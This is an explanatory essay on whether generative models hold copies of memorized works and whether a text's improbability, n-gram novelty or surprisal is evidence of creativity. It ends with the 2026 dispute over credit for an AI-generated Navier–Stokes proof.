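*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) sets out the dispute. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits it discusses, and Cooper worked on many of the extraction studies.

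The argument that a model can contain a copy starts from the US statute, which covers works that people can perceive or reproduce only "with the aid of a machine". A compressed photograph is a copy, although the file doesn't look like a picture. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that if a model can write out long passages of *Harry Potter*, its parameters must encode those passages. The US Copyright Office also holds that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy.

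Opponents reply that a model stores statistical relationships, not files, and that it produces the text only in response to a suitable prompt. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper answer that a brain scan needs a separate system to produce the image, whereas the model generates the text itself. A prompt can bring out memorized text, but a properly controlled test rules out the prompt as the source of the words.

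They expect US courts to take a middle position, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because it can generate nearly the whole book from its opening. If a passage appears only once in 1,000 or more tries, they think the model probably doesn't contain a copy. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the model beforehand, and a model can generate more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can likewise produce any novel that someone types into it, without containing the novel beforehand.

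Lemley and Cooper themselves see a difficulty with this argument. A memorized passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may be 100,000 times as probable as any alternative, and a deterministic search may then find it every time. The number of tries needed to produce the passage therefore depends partly on the decoding method, although the parameters that would hold the copy stay the same. Lemley and Cooper's standard is also far stricter than the matched-control test for memorization.

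Courts have reached different conclusions:

| Case | Decision |
|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | The model contained copies of song lyrics that it had memorized. OpenAI's appeal was pending in 2026. |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (England, 2025) | An image model was not an infringing copy of the images used to train it. |
| Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta (California, 2025) | Training on books was fair use, a defense that permits some copying. |
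| Justice v. Uncharted Labs (New York, May 2026) | A model's outputs do not count as adaptations of works merely because the model trained on them. |

The German and English decisions concerned different models, media and evidence, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. In the two California cases, the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. By mid-2026, no US court had decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. If a court finds that a model does contain a copy, the developer could still argue that the copy is fair use, or that it is too hard to retrieve to matter.

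## Improbable text as evidence of creativity

A text can match no earlier work and still be worthless, as a string of random words usually is. Psychologists' standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, therefore requires something to be both novel and suited to its purpose. The philosopher Margaret Boden requires novelty, surprise and value.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has an idea that is new to her but more than 2,000 years old. An idea is new to a language model, roughly speaking, if it appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. To show that nobody has had an idea before, we would have to search everything people have written, published or not.

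### From improbable to creative

People who cite a text's improbability as evidence of creativity usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The text was extremely improbable.
2. So whoever or whatever wrote it did not copy it.
3. So the text is new.
4. So the text is creative.

Text can be improbable and new without being creative. If a program draws 300 tokens uniformly at random from a model's vocabulary, the resulting string is extremely improbable. The program copied nothing, and almost certainly nobody has written the string before, but the string is gibberish.

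The argument fails at step 2 if the text is rare and memorized. Suppose a model has memorized an obscure diary and outputs a page of it. A reference model that never trained on the diary may assign the page a tiny probability, even though the page is a copy. The model that produced the page would assign it a high probability, but outsiders often can't get that probability.

A sentence can be creative without being improbable. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Death of the Novel(ty)* that a professional writer rated "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative after reading it in its story, because it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. The sentence is made of very common word sequences.

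Any ordinary 300-token paragraph also passes the first three steps, even a story about a lost dog much like others the chatbot has written. A long text can easily contain new wording, so researchers measure the novelty of shorter pieces of text.

### N-gram novelty

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. N-gram novelty is the degree to which a text's n-grams are rare or absent in a reference corpus, a large collection of earlier writing.

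One way to measure it is the infini-gram probability, which comes from counting instead of from a neural network. For each word, a program finds c, the longest run of words immediately before it that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Then

P(next word) = (times c occurs followed by that word) / (times c occurs)

Saakyan and colleagues measure an expression's n-gram novelty by its perplexity, which they calculate from the probability of each word given the words before it. In the phrase "the heart, where blood gathers", for example, "gathers" would have a probability of 0.5% if "heart, where blood" never occurred in the corpus but "where blood" occurred 2,000 times and was followed by "gathers" in 10 of them (these counts are invented).

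This method can detect the recited diary. If the corpus contains even one copy, then after the first few words c extends back to the start of the recited page, and the next word always follows it, so its probability is 1 and the page scores as not novel at all. But when c occurs only once, the probability can only be 1 or 0, which is a crude estimate of how surprising a word is. A single zero also makes the perplexity infinite unless the program replaces it with a small number.

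The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts matches instead. For each length L from 5 to 12, it takes the share of a text's words that belong to no run of L or more words found in the corpus. The index is the sum of these eight shares, so it lies between 0 and 8. Suppose half the words in a story fall within six-word matches, and there are no other matches of five words or more. The shares are 0.5 for L = 5 and L = 6, and 1 for the six longer lengths, which gives an index of 7.

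A high score on either measure is good evidence against long verbatim copying from the corpus. It doesn't rule out translation, a borrowed plot, or copying from a text outside the corpus. Small changes can also give a copied text a high Creativity Index. If somebody copies a story but replaces every fifth word with a synonym, no run of more than four words survives, and the index may be close to 8, which is about what random words would score.

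### Asking professional writers

Saakyan and colleagues tested how well n-gram novelty predicts expert judgments. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and had two open models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 32B, write 25 passages each from summaries of the originals. They later added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Twenty-six professional writers read the passages closely and judged whether highlighted expressions made sense alone, fitted their context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative for a given writer if it met all three conditions. The writers made 8,618 annotations, covering 2,783 expressions.

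Expressions that were more novel, as measured by perplexity, were more likely to be rated creative. Each increase of one standard deviation in log-perplexity multiplied the odds of a creative rating by 1.96. If an expression with average log-perplexity had a 6% chance of being rated creative, one that was a standard deviation higher would have about an 11% chance.

Yet the writers rated expressions in the most novel quarter as not creative about 91% of the time. Both results can hold because creative expressions are rare: the writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel, so even when the odds double, most expressions are still not rated creative. N-gram novelty also misses some creative expressions. Of those that at least one writer rated creative, a quarter had below-average perplexity and 8% were in the lowest quarter.

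Part of the 91% may come from differences in taste. The writers' agreement about novelty was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what coin tosses would produce. That is only slightly higher than the score of about 0.74 they would get if each marked a random 7% of expressions, because they would agree about most of the expressions they left unmarked. Still, 79% of the most novel expressions received no creative ratings.

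N-gram novelty had no measurable effect on whether an expression fitted its context in human writing, but each standard deviation increase in novelty reduced the odds of fitting by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo 2. One expression that didn't fit, written by GPT-5, described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The odds of being rated creative were about half as high for expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human ones, though ten passages are a small sample.

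The Creativity Index did better in a separate test, where it helped predict which of two passages expert writers would prefer. But every pair consisted of a person's imitation of a famous author and a model's, so the index might have succeeded by picking out the human text, whether or not that text was more creative. It also added no measurable information once the analysis included a count of novel expressions identified by GPT-5.

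### Are people more surprising than models?

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) compares the surprisal of human and machine fiction. Each of 28 models was given part of a professional writer's story, generated the next sentence at temperature 1, and then scored both its own sentence and the writer's. The writer's sentence typically had two to four times as much surprisal per token, depending on the model.

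This comparison favors the human writers because each model scores its own output. A model's errors in predicting human text raise the surprisal of that text, but not of the model's own samples. A model trained only on French newspapers would assign extremely high surprisal to English nursery rhymes, but that would not show that the rhymes are more creative than the news.

Sui checked for this effect by having a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the human authors' sentences and those of four other models. The ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16, including a drop from 3.30 to 1.02 for OLMo 3 7B on *New Yorker* stories. Most of the original gap therefore reflected distance from the scoring model. The remaining difference may reflect distance too if language models resemble each other more than they resemble people, an assumption behind the Binoculars detector.

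Other kinds of writing had similar gaps. When models scored both human text and their own continuations, the human text had about 3.1 times the surprisal for stories and student essays, and 3.3 times for Reuters news reports. If the ratio measured creativity, we would hardly expect it to be higher for news reports than for stories.

Another of Sui's measures, how much the story so far reduces the surprisal of the next sentence, held up better with the separate scorer. For *New Yorker* stories, the reduction was 1.31 nats per token for the human writers' sentences and 1.73 to 1.93 for the models'. The writers' sentences followed less closely from what came before, and this gap was wider for stories than for essays or news. That fits the common complaint that models write the obvious next thing. But a sentence taken from an unrelated story would depend on the context even less, so a low figure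 may indicate that a sentence is irrelevant rather than inventive.

Sui also tested whether more surprising sentences were better, using a program trained on expert preferences to score their quality. Scores rose slightly with surprisal, with average correlations of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for model continuations. In about a third of the comparisons, scores peaked at high surprisal and then declined, and in others they leveled off. The peaks for human text averaged about two standard deviations above mean surprisal. These results fit the idea that good writing is unpredictable up to a point, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank, far too little for judging a particular story.

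### Readers' ratings of whole stories

Readers' ratings give no more support to the automatic measures. Tutone and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index in their 2026 experiment with 100 human and 100 machine stories, in which perplexity had a weak negative correlation with ratings. The index's correlation with rated creativity was 0.07, and its correlation with any of ten related qualities, including originality and surprise, was at most 0.11.

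These correlations may be too low. Each story had only about two ratings, and random disagreement between readers pulls correlations toward zero. Most of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation, which replaces the exact wording the index measures. Even so, the results give no reason to use the index in place of readers.

Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 70B gave every machine-written story the maximum creativity score of 5. Readers gave the machine stories an average of 3.27 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance. For the human stories, the model's ratings of surprise had almost no correlation with readers' ratings.

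Novelty measures may work better when they compare a text with similar ones. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 very short Persian literary texts on five themes, such as love and despair. They measured how unusual each text was in general and compared with others on its theme. These simple measures matched people's originality ratings about as well as the best language-model judge did. A text on an assigned theme is already likely to be somewhat appropriate, so its novelty is better evidence of creativity than the novelty of an arbitrary string. Readers' originality ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with their overall creativity ratings, so originality was only part of what they valued.

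### Raising the temperature

People sometimes call temperature a model's creativity setting, because a higher temperature produces more unusual text. It does so by making all improbable tokens more likely, whether or not they fit. In the earlier example of words following "I really like", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "gravel" from 5% to 12%. The average surprisal of the sampled words, scored at temperature 1, would rise from 1.19 to 1.37 nats.

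This makes the text less probable by construction, so the higher surprisal is not evidence that the model had better ideas. Sui similarly notes that changing the temperature could close the gap between people and models without changing what the model is doing.

A higher temperature can help a writer who selects from the results. It flattens the model's distribution, so an unusual but fitting word with a probability of 0.1% becomes more likely to appear in a batch of drafts. It also produces more bad drafts, so somebody has to recognize the good one. Part of the creativity then lies in the selection, which the text's probability doesn't measure.

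### Appropriateness as a specification

Improbability can't distinguish a good line from noise because so many lines are equally improbable. A good line does something that very few of the others would do, such as completing a rhyme or making sense of an earlier scene. Appropriateness is therefore a specification, like the pattern in a suspicious run of coin tosses.

As with coin tosses, it matters how we choose the specification. A request for a limerick about tax law that never mentions money sets a target before the model writes anything. A critic who starts from the finished text has much more freedom. A critic who wanted to admire the embarrassed chairs could say that they express the awkwardness of praying in an empty room. The more such readings would have satisfied the critic, the weaker the evidence, just as an effective p-value grows with the number of patterns that would have impressed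 us. We can't count possible interpretations as we counted names in a poem, but a blind comparison gives some protection. If readers who don't know which text is being tested prefer it to others written for the same request, its admirers haven't simply invented a standard to fit it.

Some creative works change people's idea of what is appropriate, so a standard fixed in advance may wrongly exclude them. A reader in 1900 with a checklist for good poems might have rejected most of the poetry that later readers admired. Saakyan and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting deliberate violations of normal usage, as in surreal writing. A standard fixed in advance is therefore better for confirming creativity than for ruling it out.

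Meeting the request isn't enough to show creativity either, since a limerick copied from a tax lawyer's newsletter would also meet it. Checking the text against the request helps rule out noise, and searching for earlier versions helps rule out copying. The search is harder when the possible source is unpublished, as a recent dispute in mathematics illustrates.

### A proof of an old problem

Mathematical problems have unusually clear specifications. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling the question and stated it in four precise versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

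On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of versions C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof in 88 hours. In the proof, a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. Another model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

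We can rule out luck here without knowing the proof's probability under any model. Suppose a fluent writer who understood nothing about the problem had one chance in 10⁵⁰ (a made-up figure) of producing a valid proof on any attempt. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Even if every token had begun a new attempt, the probability of a lucky proof would be no more than about 10⁻³⁹. Having four versions of the problem to choose from hardly changes this probability, and the institute had fixed all four long before the model existed.

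A proof checker tests whether an argument is valid, so it would accept a copied proof as readily as an original one. An n-gram search wouldn't establish originality either, because unpublished drafts are not in a public corpus, and a mathematician can borrow a method without borrowing any wording.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same kind of problem. By Buckmaster's account, on August 15 they found a breakdown, with a smooth outside force, in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes Buckmaster's statement that the two had worked for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, heavily. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts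 into Codex.

Buckmaster's suspicion is based on the timing and the method. OpenAI started its effort on September 1, after it had heard about the pair's progress. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster wrote that the use of smooth forcing was "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that approach. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. He also alleges that OpenAI wanted to leave Alpöge off a joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

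OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort, but says the rumor was that two of the institute's prize problems had been solved. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. Its agents had also solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced version first and says it offered them a joint announcement. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

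OpenAI considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but "cannot rule out" that it did. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. That answer covers direct access to the drafts, but not training on them. The pair's account type also matters, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science could not establish which terms applied to Buckmaster.

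The timing is weak evidence of borrowing from the drafts, because the rumor explains it equally well. The shared method is stronger evidence, but the model and the drafts could both have drawn it from a common source. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the forcing approach that the model used, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Version C of the prize problem also allows an outside force, which gave an agent trying to prove that version a reason to consider one. But human mathematicians had the same version of the problem, and few of them were pursuing the method.

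The unforced Euler result suggests that the model had not absorbed the pair's drafts, because a model that had would more naturally have reproduced their forced result. It could still have learned a general technique from the drafts and applied it elsewhere. Alternatively, the rumor itself may have mentioned forcing, in which case OpenAI could have borrowed the direction of the research without anyone opening a draft.

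OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. These would show whether anybody had suggested that the agents use forcing, but only the training records could show whether the drafts had influenced the model. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. An investigator could also check whether the two projects share arbitrary choices, such as the same unnecessary detour. Those would be better evidence than a shared method, for the same reason that shared errors are.
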